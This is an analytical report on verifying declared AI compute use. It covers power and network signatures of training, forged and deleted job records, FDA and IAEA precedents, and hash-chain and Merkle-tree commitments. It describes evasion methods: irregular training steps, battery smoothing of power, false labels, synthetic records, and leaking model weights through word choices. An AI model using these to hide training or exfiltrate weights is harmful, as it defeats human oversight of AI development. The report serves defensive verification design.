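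The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second, which rules out ordinary billing meters.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to disguise a training run, and nearly all of them failed. The most effective one made the training steps irregular and hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Running the meter for longer would have caught almost none of the rest.

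The irregular steps also made training less efficient. In a test on a real model with only 30 million parameters, this disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for large models, an operator trying to match an ordinary 10^25 FLOP run would need about 13.5 million of the illustrative facility's accelerator-hours instead of 7 million. The run would then use more than 6% of the facility's capacity for the quarter, making it easier to find by compute accounting. A weaker version of the disguise needed 267% more compute. Nobody has measured the extra compute needed at a realistic scale.

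Applying this to the illustrative facility presents two difficulties. The test rule allows training as long as the operator declares it, so the site's meter would probably pick up a training rhythm even if every record were true. Inspectors would need meters on separate rows of machines, so that they could compare each row's readings with the node lists in the job records. A training run could also be too small to detect. The simulated meter detected training that made up as little as 20% of the AI load, but a 10^25 FLOP run spread evenly over the quarter would use only about 3% of the accelerators.

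Steps lasting 6 seconds would also be too slow for the search by Kimpson and colleagues, which covered rhythms corresponding to steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Inspectors could search for slower rhythms, but they would need longer pieces of the trace.

An operator could make the site's power use look flat at the meter by charging batteries during each dip and drawing on them during each peak. Operators may install batteries for honest reasons, because large swings in demand cause problems for the electricity grid. Inspectors could still measure the swings by placing a second meter between the batteries and the accelerators.

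False alarms are another concern because the researchers modeled the inference workload themselves and have not checked their model against a real service. They also found that an A100's power-management system produces its own slow rhythm when the load varies.

### What inspectors would have to trust and keep

An operator's ordinary telemetry is the easiest trace to obtain but the least trustworthy, because the operator's software collects it and could fake the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if hardware prevents this. The chip would have to protect its counters from tampering, sign the readings before sending them, and confirm that the monitoring software was genuine. Inspectors who use their own probes don't need to trust the chip, but they need access to the machines and a way to stop the operator from interfering with the probes.

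All four methods need a trace of a job's power or chip activity, so inspectors can apply them to a past job only if somebody recorded a trace while the job ran and kept it. The last column below gives the estimated size of one quarter's traces at the illustrative facility, assuming 2 bytes for each raw probe sample and 8 bytes for any other reading.

| Study | Source of the readings | What inspectors have to trust | Data for one quarter |
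|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters in each chip, once a second | Protected counters and monitoring software | 56 terabytes |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on each chip's power cables, 10 million samples a second | Their own probe | 16 million terabytes |
| Kimpson and colleagues | One meter on the site's supply, at least twice a second | Their own meter, and that no battery hides the rhythm | 0.1 gigabytes |
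| Kimpson | A probe on each chip's power cable, about 200,000 samples a second | Their own probe and the reference recordings | 310,000 terabytes |

Kimpson's monitor reduces each five-second sample to 25 numbers. Storing only those numbers for 100,000 probes over three months would take about 31 terabytes. Nobody is likely to store the raw output for that long, and without it inspectors couldn't go back to the original signal if someone later discovered a better test or a new way to disguise a job.

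The telemetry that operators already keep would often be too coarse to show the rhythm of a job's steps. In the Acme data center, the monitoring software took readings every 15 seconds. If run_a's steps lasted 1.5 seconds, ten would pass between readings. Inspectors could still use such readings to see when a group of machines became busy, how much memory the job used, and whether all the machines stopped together.

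### Traffic between machines

Network records have a similar limitation, but totals alone can give inspectors useful evidence. Flow logs list which machines sent data to which others, when, and how much, but not the contents. Switch port counters keep a running total of the data passing through each connection, which monitoring software typically saves at regular intervals. Operators use both to find faults and congestion.

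Neither flow logs nor port counters give a complete record of network traffic. Many flow logs record only a sample of the traffic to save space. AI clusters often have a separate high-speed network for their accelerators, and a flow log from the ordinary network would omit that network's traffic. A port counter may reset to zero when the switch restarts. Inspectors also need a cabling map to match each port to a machine in the job records.

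With that map, they can compare a job's traffic with what synchronized training should produce. Suppose run_a trained the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and each copy of the model occupied eight machines. The 512 machines would hold 64 copies. Each machine would store an eighth of the model, or 12.5 billion weights, and would produce a 2-byte correction for each of them, making 25 gigabytes per step. In a common method of combining these corrections across copies, every machine sends almost twice that amount:

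2 × (63 ÷ 64) × 25 gigabytes ≈ 49 gigabytes per step.

At one step every 1.5 seconds, each machine sends about 260 gigabits per second, or about 15,000 terabytes over the 126 hours in the job record. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because teams divide models in different ways and the calculation leaves out traffic between the eight machines that share a copy of the model.

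A chatbot sends far less data to its users than a training job sends over the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) assumes that a busy service produces 2,000 tokens per second on each GPU and that the packaging around each token adds about 200 bytes. A machine with eight GPUs would then send out about 3 megabytes per second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the training traffic.

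The comparison is less clear inside the data center, because machines that share a large model also exchange a lot of data during inference. Inspectors should look at which machines communicate as well as how much they send. If run_a was a chatbot service with 64 separate copies, each on eight machines, most of its traffic should stay within those groups of eight, whereas in training all 64 groups exchange data at every step.

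Flow logs could also reveal that a job used more machines than its record lists. If the 512 machines in run_a's node list constantly exchanged data with another 512 that the scheduler listed as idle, inspectors would want to know why.

This check is weaker against training that communicates rarely. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, such training could in theory need less than 100 megabits per second, compared with the 400 gigabits per second or more of a standard data-center connection.

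Storage logs may still list checkpoint writes after a team has deleted the checkpoints. At 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of the 100-billion-parameter model would take 1.4 terabytes. If run_a saved one every hour, it would write about 175 terabytes over its 126 hours, in regular bursts that would be unusual for a chatbot service.

### Network taps and a gateway

The operator's own switches and storage systems produce all of these records. Baker and colleagues propose separate devices called network taps, which would copy a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or possibly individual chips. Trusted computers would then check whether the sample matched the declared work. A tap would give inspectors the contents of the traffic as well as its volume, so they could in principle tell training from inference.

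Network taps are so far only a proposal, and the most useful version would be the hardest to build. To capture all traffic between chips, manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware that connects them, some of which is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chip. Taps placed farther from the chips would be easier to add to existing machines but would capture less of the traffic. Baker and colleagues expect these more distant taps to support re-execution more than to provide an independent guarantee.

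They also list the analysis itself as an unsolved problem. Nobody has shown how to confirm from a cluster's traffic that the cluster did only the declared work. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator would have to share the keys, which could weaken its security. Precise results might require a tap on every accelerator, which would mean millions of taps worldwide. Each side would also want to inspect the taps closely, because a device that copies a company's training traffic would be well suited to spying.

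Cankaya and colleagues instead propose a gateway at the edge of the data center, through which all incoming and outgoing data would pass. The gateway would hash the data and send only the hashes to the inspectors, and the operator would have to keep the original data. Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes, and the operator would hand over the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work without showing it to the inspectors. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record.

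The design tries to avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust. Simple optical parts split the light in the cables, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check what the other side's equipment is doing. The gateway would rewrite unused parts of each data packet and release packets on a fixed schedule, which would make it harder to hide messages in them.

The gateway would be most useful in cases like the chatbot tenant with 4,000 accelerators, where job records can't show whether the answers went to customers or into private training data. At the rates that Cankaya and colleagues assume, a fully busy chatbot of that size would send about 3,000 terabytes out of the building in three weeks. If almost nothing left, the answers probably stayed inside. An ordinary port counter at the edge of the site could measure this traffic, but an operator could inflate the count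 by sending meaningless data to an outside address. With the gateway, inspectors could ask for a sample of the data and have the secure facility check whether it contained real answers.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in Python but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. They cite existing equipment that does parts of the job at full speed, and they expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

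Even with a finished gateway, an operator could hide information in a model's answers by making small changes to its choice of words. In the worst case the researchers consider, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The gateway would record nothing about traffic that stays inside the building, including exchanges between machines during training. Cankaya and colleagues leave taps on the internal network to later work.

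### Lining up one job

In an inspection, these traces would be most useful together. Suppose the operator had named run_a "chat_serve" and declared it as inference, but the rest of its record was the same. Inspectors would start with the times and the list of 512 machines in that record, and collect whatever power, network, storage and health data exists for those machines and times. They could then compare the two explanations as follows.

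| Time | Scheduler record | Traces to expect from training | Traces to expect from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 6, 12:00 | Job starts on 512 machines | All the machines become busy together | Copies become busy as customers arrive |
| July 6 to 11 | Job holds the machines | Power dips about every 1.5 seconds; each machine sends about 260 gigabits per second | Power and traffic rise and fall with demand |
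| Every hour | No entry | A burst of writes totalling 1.4 terabytes | Mostly small writes, such as logs |
| July 11, 18:00 | Job ends with NODE_FAIL | One machine reports a fault, and power and traffic drop on all 512 | One copy stops, and the others could continue |
| July 12 | Second record with the same job number | The machines read the last checkpoint, and the same rhythm returns | The service loads its weights and customers return |

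Inspectors would not need every row. If power readings were available only every 15 seconds, inspectors would miss the dips but could still see all 512 machines start and stop together. Port counters saved once a minute would still show thousands of terabytes leaving each machine.

Inspectors would have to allow for differences in timing. Clocks on different systems may disagree, and a health check that runs every five minutes may report a fault several minutes after the job has stopped. Some systems record local time and others universal time, which can shift a whole trace by several hours. A good way to line up the records is to find an event that should appear in all of them, such as the failure on July 11.

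If the traces matched the training column, inspectors would have strong grounds to reject the inference label, but they should still ask the operator for an explanation. A large batch of offline inference could start on all the machines at once and produce a regular rhythm in their power use, but it would be much less likely to produce the hourly 1.4-terabyte writes and the constant traffic among all 64 groups. The operator could settle the matter by providing the job's code and some of its outputs for re-execution.

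## How records can be forged or deleted

An operator that expected inspectors to compare run_a's job record with traces from the same machines could try to alter the evidence before they arrived. Some records would be easier to alter than others. A single administrator could probably change the job database, but nobody at the data center could change the utility's own copy of the electricity bill.

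### Who can change which record

The table below assumes an ordinary commercial data center with no special protection for its records. "Direct" means a party can usually change the stored record on its own, and "by order" means it would have to get someone else to change it. The state is a government that can compel the companies under its control to cooperate. In an agreement between states, that government may be the one hiding a run.

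| Record | Tenant | Administrator | Operator's management | State | Traces a change might leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job database | Only the labels on its own jobs | Direct | By order | By order | Older backups, missing job numbers |
| Node logs | Direct on bare metal | Direct on machines the operator runs | By order | By order | Copies on other servers |
| Telemetry store | No | Direct | By order | By order | A mismatch with the utility's readings |
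| Invoices | Only its own copy | Rarely | By order | By order | The tenant's copy, bank and tax records |
| Utility bills | No | No | Only its own copy | By order | The utility's meter data |
| Network logs | No | Direct | By order | By order | Counters at the other end of a cable, outside carriers' records |
| Tenant's job records | Direct | Only with access to the tenant's machines | With the tenant's help | By order, unless the tenant is foreign | The operator's power and traffic readings |

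Administrators have the most direct control over the records because their work requires it. Administrators who can repair runaway jobs in Slurm's database can also alter accurate entries. Monitoring programs are ordinary software, which Petrie and Aarne describe as easy to modify or replace. They contrast it with firmware, the low-level code inside a device, because some devices run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The programs that collect and store a data center's readings usually lack that protection.

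A backup from before a record was changed would show what the entry used to contain. A missing job number is weaker evidence. It shows at most that an entry is gone, and numbers can also be missing from a database nobody has tampered with, for instance after an outage. The staff who changed a record may also be able to change the backup, so copies held by outsiders are stronger evidence.

### Five ways to end up with a misleading history

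Inspectors could receive a misleading history in five ways, one of which, letting records expire, may be entirely lawful.

| Act | Example | What it threatens | Check most likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False label at submission | A user submits a training job as "chat_serve" | Genuineness | Re-execution, power and network traces |
| Later editing | An administrator shortens run_a from 126 hours to one | Either, depending on the field | Capacity balance, health logs, older backups |
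| Selective deletion | An administrator removes both of run_a's records | Completeness | Drawing machine-hours from the calendar |
| Lawful expiry | The database purges every job after 60 days | Completeness | Usage summaries and meter readings, if they last longer |
| Work never recorded | Staff take machines out of the scheduler "for repair" and train on them | Completeness | Chip inventory, power readings from idle machines |

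A false label is the easiest forgery because whoever submits the job types the label. The machines and times in the record, the invoice and the electricity bill all remain accurate, so adding up accelerator-hours won't reveal the false label. Inspectors have to examine the workload itself, which the operator may also have disguised.

Editing can damage either property. Renaming run_a after it finished has the same effect as a false label at submission. Shortening its recorded duration to one hour removes 512,000 accelerator-hours from the file and leaves 125 hours unaccounted for on each of 512 machines. An operator would probably fill the gap with false entries for idle time or repairs, since an empty stretch on so many machines would attract attention. Inspectors could check those entries against power readings.

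Expiry can hide just as much without anyone editing or deleting a record by hand. Suppose inspectors arrive on April 10 to review the first quarter, and the database purges each job 60 days after it ends. The records of all jobs that ended in the first 39 days of the quarter, before February 9, are gone. The illustrative facility could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days. The operator may have chosen the setting years earlier to save space, but inspectors could not tell this from an attempt to hide jobs unless the agreement set a minimum retention period. Even an honest operator could not show from its job records what its chips had done in the purged weeks.

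### Could a whole false history look real?

An operator could also invent an entire quarter's job records. Researchers already generate artificial workload histories, mostly to test schedulers and to share data without exposing customers. Their results give some idea of how convincing an invented file could be.

In *Generating Complex, Realistic Cloud Workloads using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bergsma, Zeyl and colleagues (2021) trained a model on records of virtual machines that customers had rented from Microsoft Azure and Huawei Cloud. For each five-minute period, the model generates the number of batches (groups of requests from one user), then the size of each requested machine, and then how long each machine lasts. The last two stages use neural networks that take earlier requests into account, because real users tend to request several similar machines in a row.

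These patterns are hard to fake with the simplest methods. When Bergsma and colleagues treated every request as independent, the model's 90% range for the number of new machines on Azure contained the true number only 18% of the time. When they generated batches instead, the 90% range for the number of batches contained the true number 82.5% of the time. In forecasts of the total number of processors in use, the independent method's range never contained the true total, while the full model's range did 83% of the time. A much simpler method that generated batches without neural networks reached 88%, so a forger may not need advanced tools to get the totals about right.

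The output contains only start times, end times and requested resources. It lacks the fields inspectors would use to link a job to other evidence, such as user IDs and measurements of what the machines did.

Park, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *AI Surrogate Model for Distributed Computing Workloads*, collected more than two million job records from ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN, and tried four methods of generating similar ones. They judged two of the methods to be "almost indistinguishable from the ground truth", but they kept only nine of more than 100 columns. They also had to split up the names of the datasets that jobs used, because most names appeared only once or twice and a model could not feasibly produce them directly. An inspector who sampled an invented job would ask for its dataset, and the operator would need a real one.

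Later work covers other kinds of record. *Large Language Models as Realistic Microservice Trace Generators* (2025) uses language models to generate records of how a user's request passes through the many small programs behind an online service. *A Diffusion-Based Framework for Configurable and Realistic Multi-Storage Trace Generation* (2025) produces storage traces that closely resemble real ones from Alibaba. *TraceSynth* (2026) generates low-level operating system traces, using 32 recorded runs of each of six benchmark programs. Each generator makes only one kind of record. None makes a job database with matching power readings, network counters and storage logs, or the code and checkpoints that inspectors would need to re-execute a job.

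Inspectors could catch a careless forger by screening the job file for odd patterns, as the poor results from independent requests suggest. *GenAI for Systems* (2026), a survey, also warns that synthetic traces may not preserve extreme events and rare failures, so three months of records with no unusual hardware faults would deserve a closer look.

Screening is much weaker against a capable forger, who can run the same tests before handing over the file. Park and colleagues checked whether each column had a realistic distribution, whether pairs of columns were realistically related, and whether a program trained on the fake records could make predictions about real ones. Inspectors would probably use similar tests. A forger could also leave nearly all of a quarter's records unchanged, because a 10^25 FLOP run takes up about 3.2% of the illustrative facility's accelerator-hours. Altering the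 rest would barely change the averages.

Honest files also vary widely. For example, job counts for Seren and Kalos differ more than thirtyfold. A screen strict enough to catch small changes would flag many honest files.

Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a capable operator forged the file. Their screen passes 95% of honest files and 90% of files from capable forgers. If the file passes, the chance of forgery falls only to about 9.5%. If it fails, the chance rises to about 18%, which is a reason to draw more samples but far from proof. The same screen would be more useful against careless forgers. If it passed only 10% of their files, a pass would lower a 10% chance of forgery to about 1.2%.

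### Keeping many records consistent

The case for collecting several kinds of record is that forging one is easy but keeping many consistent is hard. Suppose the operator wants the first attempt at run_a to disappear, and claims that its 512 machines were idle. Besides the job database, it would have to deal with:

- the health log and repair ticket for the machine that failed on July 11
- about 124 million telemetry readings for each measurement, at one every 15 seconds from each accelerator
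- about 125 hourly bursts of writing in the storage logs
- traffic counters for 512 machines
- the invoice, if a tenant ran the job
- the utility's meter data

To forge the records, the operator has to know about every copy and replace each with something that fits the others. This is harder than changing a large number of readings, which software could overwrite quickly. If each of the six items had an independent 30% chance of keeping a mismatch that inspectors would notice, the inspectors would find at least one mismatch 88% of the time.

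That calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the operator controls all six items and one team changes them to fit a single story, that team can check for mismatches before inspectors do. The chance of detection might then be only slightly above 30%, or well below it. The argument therefore depends on how many record keepers are independent of the operator. Besides the tenant and the utility, these might include a supplier that replaced the failed accelerator and has its own record of the repair. A company that trains its own models and generates its own power has few such outsiders.

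Consistency is also a poor test of a false label, because most of the other records can stay as they were.

### Falsified records in drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly inspects drug factories and reads their production and laboratory records. Its warning letters describe falsified records and how investigators found them.

The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-25-30* (2025) went to Global Calcium, an Indian maker of drug ingredients. At an inspection in the summer of 2024, investigators saw records in which the same equipment made two different ingredients at the same time. Global Calcium later acknowledged that its production head had directed staff to create false manufacturing records so the company could claim incentives for production at one plant.

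This supports the consistency argument, since the company controlled all the records and still failed to make them agree. The data-center equivalent would be two jobs that each held all eight of the same machine's accelerators during the same hour. However, a program can find such overlaps in seconds, and a forger working with a job database would probably run one.

Global Calcium also deleted files during the visit. On the first morning, investigators noticed spreadsheets about production on an office computer. When they came back the next day to review them, the files were gone, and nobody could recover them during the inspection. The company said staff had deleted them to "avoid unwanted conversation" with the investigators. Data center inspectors would do better to copy or seal important files when they first see them.

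In other cases, investigators relied on audit trails, automatic records of what each user did on an instrument and when. The software company Ofni Systems republishes parts of FDA letters that describe two such cases. In *Failure to maintain complete data*, the audit trail showed that someone had permanently deleted a test run. An analyst explained that the laboratory normally ran more tests than its procedure required and then deleted the bad results. In *Data Integrity*, the trail showed that analysts had set an instrument's clock back and repeated tests, leaving only the passing results. RAPS's *FDA Warns Two Drugmakers in China and India* reports that the drugmaker USV found 25 deleted results in the audit trails of two instruments that tested for sterility.

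An audit trail helps only if it is turned on. Ofni Systems' *No audit trail function was enabled* describes a laboratory where analysts could delete anything in a folder named "Test". Because the folder had no audit trail, the company couldn't establish who had run which tests or when someone had deleted them.

The evidence can also be ambiguous. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026) reports that an instrument's audit trail at Ava, an Illinois drugmaker, showed no activity from September 23 to 30, 2025, although the laboratory's usage log listed tests in that period. An analyst said the system often crashed. The letter does not establish whether the tests never happened or the trail failed to record them. Inspectors at a data center would face the same doubt if the scheduler listed a job in a week with no stored telemetry.

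Ava's analysts also ran unofficial trial tests on samples. In one case, the trial results were outside the allowed range, and the laboratory repeated the test and reported only the passing result. The laboratory notebook did not mention the trials, but investigators found the instrument's output from them. Similarly, computing work that bypasses the scheduler is missing from the scheduler's records but may appear in records kept closer to the machine. Ava's analysts could also modify and delete data, and some shared a username, so it would be hard to tell from any log who had made a change.

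Some deletions have an innocent explanation. Another FDA letter, *Warning Letter*, describes about 36 deleted files or folders that investigators reported in a computer's recycle bin. The company said they were working copies and that the originals were still in the database. FDA called the response inadequate because the company had not gone back to assess the effect on its data. Data center inspectors should expect similar explanations and ask to see the originals.

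These cases are an imperfect guide to data centers. Drug laboratories usually buy their instruments and audit trail software from outside manufacturers. A data center's administrators often run the software that would keep such a trail, so they might be able to switch it off or edit the trail unless it is protected. FDA also has strong leverage over companies that want to sell in the United States. For example, it placed Global Calcium's products on an import alert in December 2024. An international inspectorate might have nothing comparable. The letters also describe only the falsifications that FDA caught, so they can't show how often investigators miss one.

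### The staff who would have to take part

A falsification that involves many people is more likely to leak. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but it is unclear how effective these programs would be, because that depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

The five acts need different numbers of people. For a false label, the operator may need only the person who writes the declaration. The researchers would know that they had trained a model but might not know what the operator had told inspectors about it. To remove run_a from every system, the operator would probably need the people who manage the scheduler, telemetry, storage and network, and possibly someone in billing. The researchers and the technician who repaired the failed machine would also remember the run.

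If each person who knows about a falsification has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 18% with 10 such people and about 87% with 100. The real figures could be much lower, because people who work together influence each other, and a government can choose loyal staff and punish those who talk.

The Global Calcium case shows the danger of relying too much on staff. Redica, a company that analyzes drug inspections, quotes FDA's finding that production employees took part in creating batch records, cleaning records and equipment logs "for activities that did not occur". Redica adds that the factory's quality department, which was supposed to check the records independently, was complicit. In the warning letter, FDA describes contradictory records and deleted files but does not mention a whistleblower.

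Interviews can still help, since people who have to invent details may contradict each other. Inspectors could ask a technician, a network engineer and a researcher separately what happened to the 512 machines on the evening of July 11. After the inspection, the FDA told Global Calcium to arrange interviews with current and former employees, preferably conducted by a qualified outsider. Former employees may be especially useful because the company has less power over them. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected.

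### When one state controls every record

Checking whether records agree largely fails to expose forgery if one government controls the operator, the tenant and the utility, because it can have all three change their records to match. Staff who object may have no safe way to report it. Petrie and Aarne note that cloud providers could act as trusted intermediaries under a country's own regulations, but an international agreement may have no party that every state would trust with such detailed information. Inspectors would have to rely on sources outside the government's control, such as foreign tenants and suppliers, intelligence agencies, or their own measurements.

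North Korea's nuclear declaration is a useful precedent because one government controlled every record. In May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. It said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in 1990, in a single campaign at a plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the process. The makeup of both depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so they should have matched each other and the declared history. According to IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to emerge that July. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, published in the same report, Director General Hans Blix compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match". The waste pointed to plutonium that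 North Korea had not declared, and the plutonium pointed to waste that inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested several processing campaigns instead of one.

Satellite pictures added to the suspicion. North Korea had shown officials what looked like a one-story building, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower level that landscaping now hid. Other pictures showed workers covering what looked like a waste site with earth and planting trees on it. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are easy to hide, but that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic meters of waste. At that rate, separating a significant quantity, 8 kilograms, would produce about 1,600 cubic meters.

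AI training also has a small product, the model's weights, and a large by-product, heat. Inspectors can't sample the heat later, as they sampled nuclear waste, which lasts for decades, because the heat dissipates almost immediately.

A finished model may be the closest equivalent to a nuclear sample. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that observers could check whether every publicly available model matches a training run that a developer has verifiably reported. A model with no matching run would be strong evidence of a missing record, much as the waste was. However, an operator could avoid this check by keeping the model private.

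Blix told the Security Council that analysis of the samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Data center inspectors could similarly prove that a record was false without being able to tell whether it hid a small experiment or a run of 10^25 FLOP.

To resolve the question, the IAEA asked for historical records and access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on March 12, 1993, it announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board found it in non-compliance on April 1. A year later, North Korea began unloading fuel from the reactor. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted Blix's warning that, if the unloading continued, the agency would within days be unable to set aside fuel rods for later measurement, and so unable to verify how much plutonium the country had produced. According to the IAEA's *Report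 by the Director General* (2002), the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration a decade after receiving it.

A suspected operator could delete checkpoints and logs while its government argued about access. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. Inspectors could then report a breach without proving what the missing records contained, although North Korea's case shows that a finding of non-compliance may not produce the evidence.

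## Making records hard to alter

By the time the IAEA asked North Korea for historical records, the country had had years to change them. An agreement on AI could remove most of that opportunity by requiring each operator to send inspectors a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of its records at that moment, every hour or day. If the operator later shortened run_a's record or deleted it, the file would no longer match the fingerprint. The mathematics is decades old and takes almost no computing power to use. A commitment can't show that a record was true when the operator wrote it, so several proposals would have the chips or the inspectors' own equipment make the records instead.

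### Chaining records together

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a hash, usually 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the latest record and the hash before it:

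Y1 = hash(record 1)

Y2 = hash(Y1, record 2)

Y3 = hash(Y2, record 3)

and so on. Anyone who holds Y8 has a fingerprint of all eight records in order. If the operator edits record 3, then Y3 changes, and so does every value after it.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and protects log entries a machine wrote before an attacker took it over. Their earlier paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps. The machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to authenticate the latest value in the log's hash chain, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. Because the hash can't be reversed, an attacker who seizes the machine gets the current key but none of the earlier ones. The attacker can delete old entries but can't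 forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the gap when the two next communicate.

A dishonest operator is harder to guard against because it controls the machine from the beginning. It could keep a copy of the first key and recreate all the others. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker gains control. Erasing keys would therefore give inspectors little assurance, and they would need to receive values from the chain regularly, while the records were still new.

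Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that one record belongs, inspectors may have to check every entry between two values they hold. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events. The paper's own system, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

### Eight records in a tree

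Suppose a small site writes eight job records in a day, R1 to R8, and R3 is the first attempt at run_a. The operator hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value is left. These hashes form a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root.

| Level | How the operator computes it |
|---|---|
| Records | H1 = hash(R1), H2 = hash(R2), and so on to H8 |
| Pairs | H1–2 = hash(H1, H2), and likewise H3–4, H5–6 and H7–8 |
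| Halves | H1–4 = hash(H1–2, H3–4) and H5–8 = hash(H5–6, H7–8) |
| Root | H1–8 = hash(H1–4, H5–8) |

The operator sends the 32-byte root to the inspectors that night and keeps the records.

Three months later, the inspectors ask for R3. The operator hands it over with the hashes H4, H1–2 and H5–8. The inspectors hash R3 to get H3, combine it with H4 to get H3–4, combine that with H1–2 to get H1–4, and combine that with H5–8. If the result equals the root they already hold, they know R3 was in the file that night, without having seen the other seven records.

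Suppose the operator had changed R3 in the meantime to show that run_a lasted one hour instead of 126. The edit would change H3, and therefore H3–4, H1–4 and the root. To hide it, the operator would have to find other hashes that led from the edited record to the old root, which is as hard as breaking the hash function.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. If the illustrative facility produced records at Seren's rate, more than 14 million in a quarter, the proof for any one record would contain 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

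Inspectors also need to know that each new root extends the previous one. Suppose the operator had sent a root at noon, when the file held six records:

noon root = hash(H1–4, H5–6).

At midnight, it sends the new root, H1–8. To prove that it has only added records since noon, it also supplies H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8. The inspectors combine the first two and check the result against the noon root. They then combine all three and check the result against the midnight root. If both match, the first six records are the same in both versions. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof, although their trees fill the empty places slightly differently.

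The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Each log's operator signs its roots, and outsiders check them. According to Google, any user can easily confirm that a log contains an entry, but only a few dedicated auditors would download the whole dataset for a full audit. Similarly, data-center inspectors could confirm a sampled job record with a few hashes, but they would need the whole file to check that no two jobs were listed as using the same machine at the same time.

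### How inspectors would use the roots

An operator could start with its existing software, exporting the day's records each night, building a tree from them and sending off the root. When inspectors later drew machine-hours at random, the operator would reveal only the matching records and prove that each belonged to a root from the right day. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than the two or so job records per second that the illustrative facility would produce at Seren's rate.

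Daily roots would leave the operator at most a day to edit an entry, and hourly roots at most an hour. If each job's submission, start and end had to be separate log entries, the roots would also force a dishonest operator to choose run_a's false label before the job ran. If it claimed that the 512 machines were idle, it would have to do so before it knew that one of them would fail on July 11 and leave a trace in the health log and a repair ticket.

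Honest administrators sometimes need to correct records, for example when the database lists a job as running after it has ended. Under this system, they would add a correction and leave the original entry in place, so inspectors would see both.

A root reveals very little about the records, but job records are fairly predictable, so an inspector could work out a record's contents by hashing every plausible version and looking for a match among the hashes in a proof. To prevent this, the operator can add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, and reveal the number only if it shows inspectors that record. It can also hash each field separately, which would let it show run_a's times and machines without the username.

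Crosby and Wallach give each branch of the tree a summary of the entries beneath it. Inspectors could then ask for every job on more than 1,000 accelerators and get proof that the operator had left out none of those committed to the log. If the summaries gave total accelerator-hours, inspectors could also sample jobs with probability proportional to their size, without seeing the full list. The same method lets an operator delete old entries and prove that it deleted only those the rules allowed.

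Inspectors don't need to read the records right away. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers could keep the logs unless an incident made them necessary, as with an aircraft's black box, or that regulators could get them after a fixed delay, when they would reveal less about current research. Roots make a long delay safer because they prevent the operator from rewriting the logs in the meantime.

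### False, missing and newly deleted entries

A Merkle root makes later edits to a log detectable, but it doesn't show whether the original entries were true. If someone submitted run_a as "chat_serve", the tree would preserve the false label. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that puts training logs in a Merkle tree and stores only the root on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of. The paper calls the result "evidence that cannot be denied". This fairly describes the protection against later edits, but an operator that controls the training software can still log a false event.

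Roots also can't show that the operator logged everything, because work that bypassed the scheduler has no entry to hash. However, they stop the operator from filling the gap afterwards. If inspectors sample an hour on a machine and the committed file has no record for it, the operator can't write one the night before the visit and pass it off as part of that file.

The newest entries are the least secure because the inspectors do not yet hold a root that covers them. Suppose the inspectors hold the noon root, which covers six records. The operator writes R7 and R8, then deletes both before midnight. The midnight root covers the same six records, so the consistency check passes.

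Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing entry when it finishes a log, so a missing closing entry shows that someone has cut off the end. A data center's log never finishes, so inspectors would need roots at short, fixed intervals, including intervals in which no job ran. Otherwise, the operator could explain a missing root by saying that no job had run.

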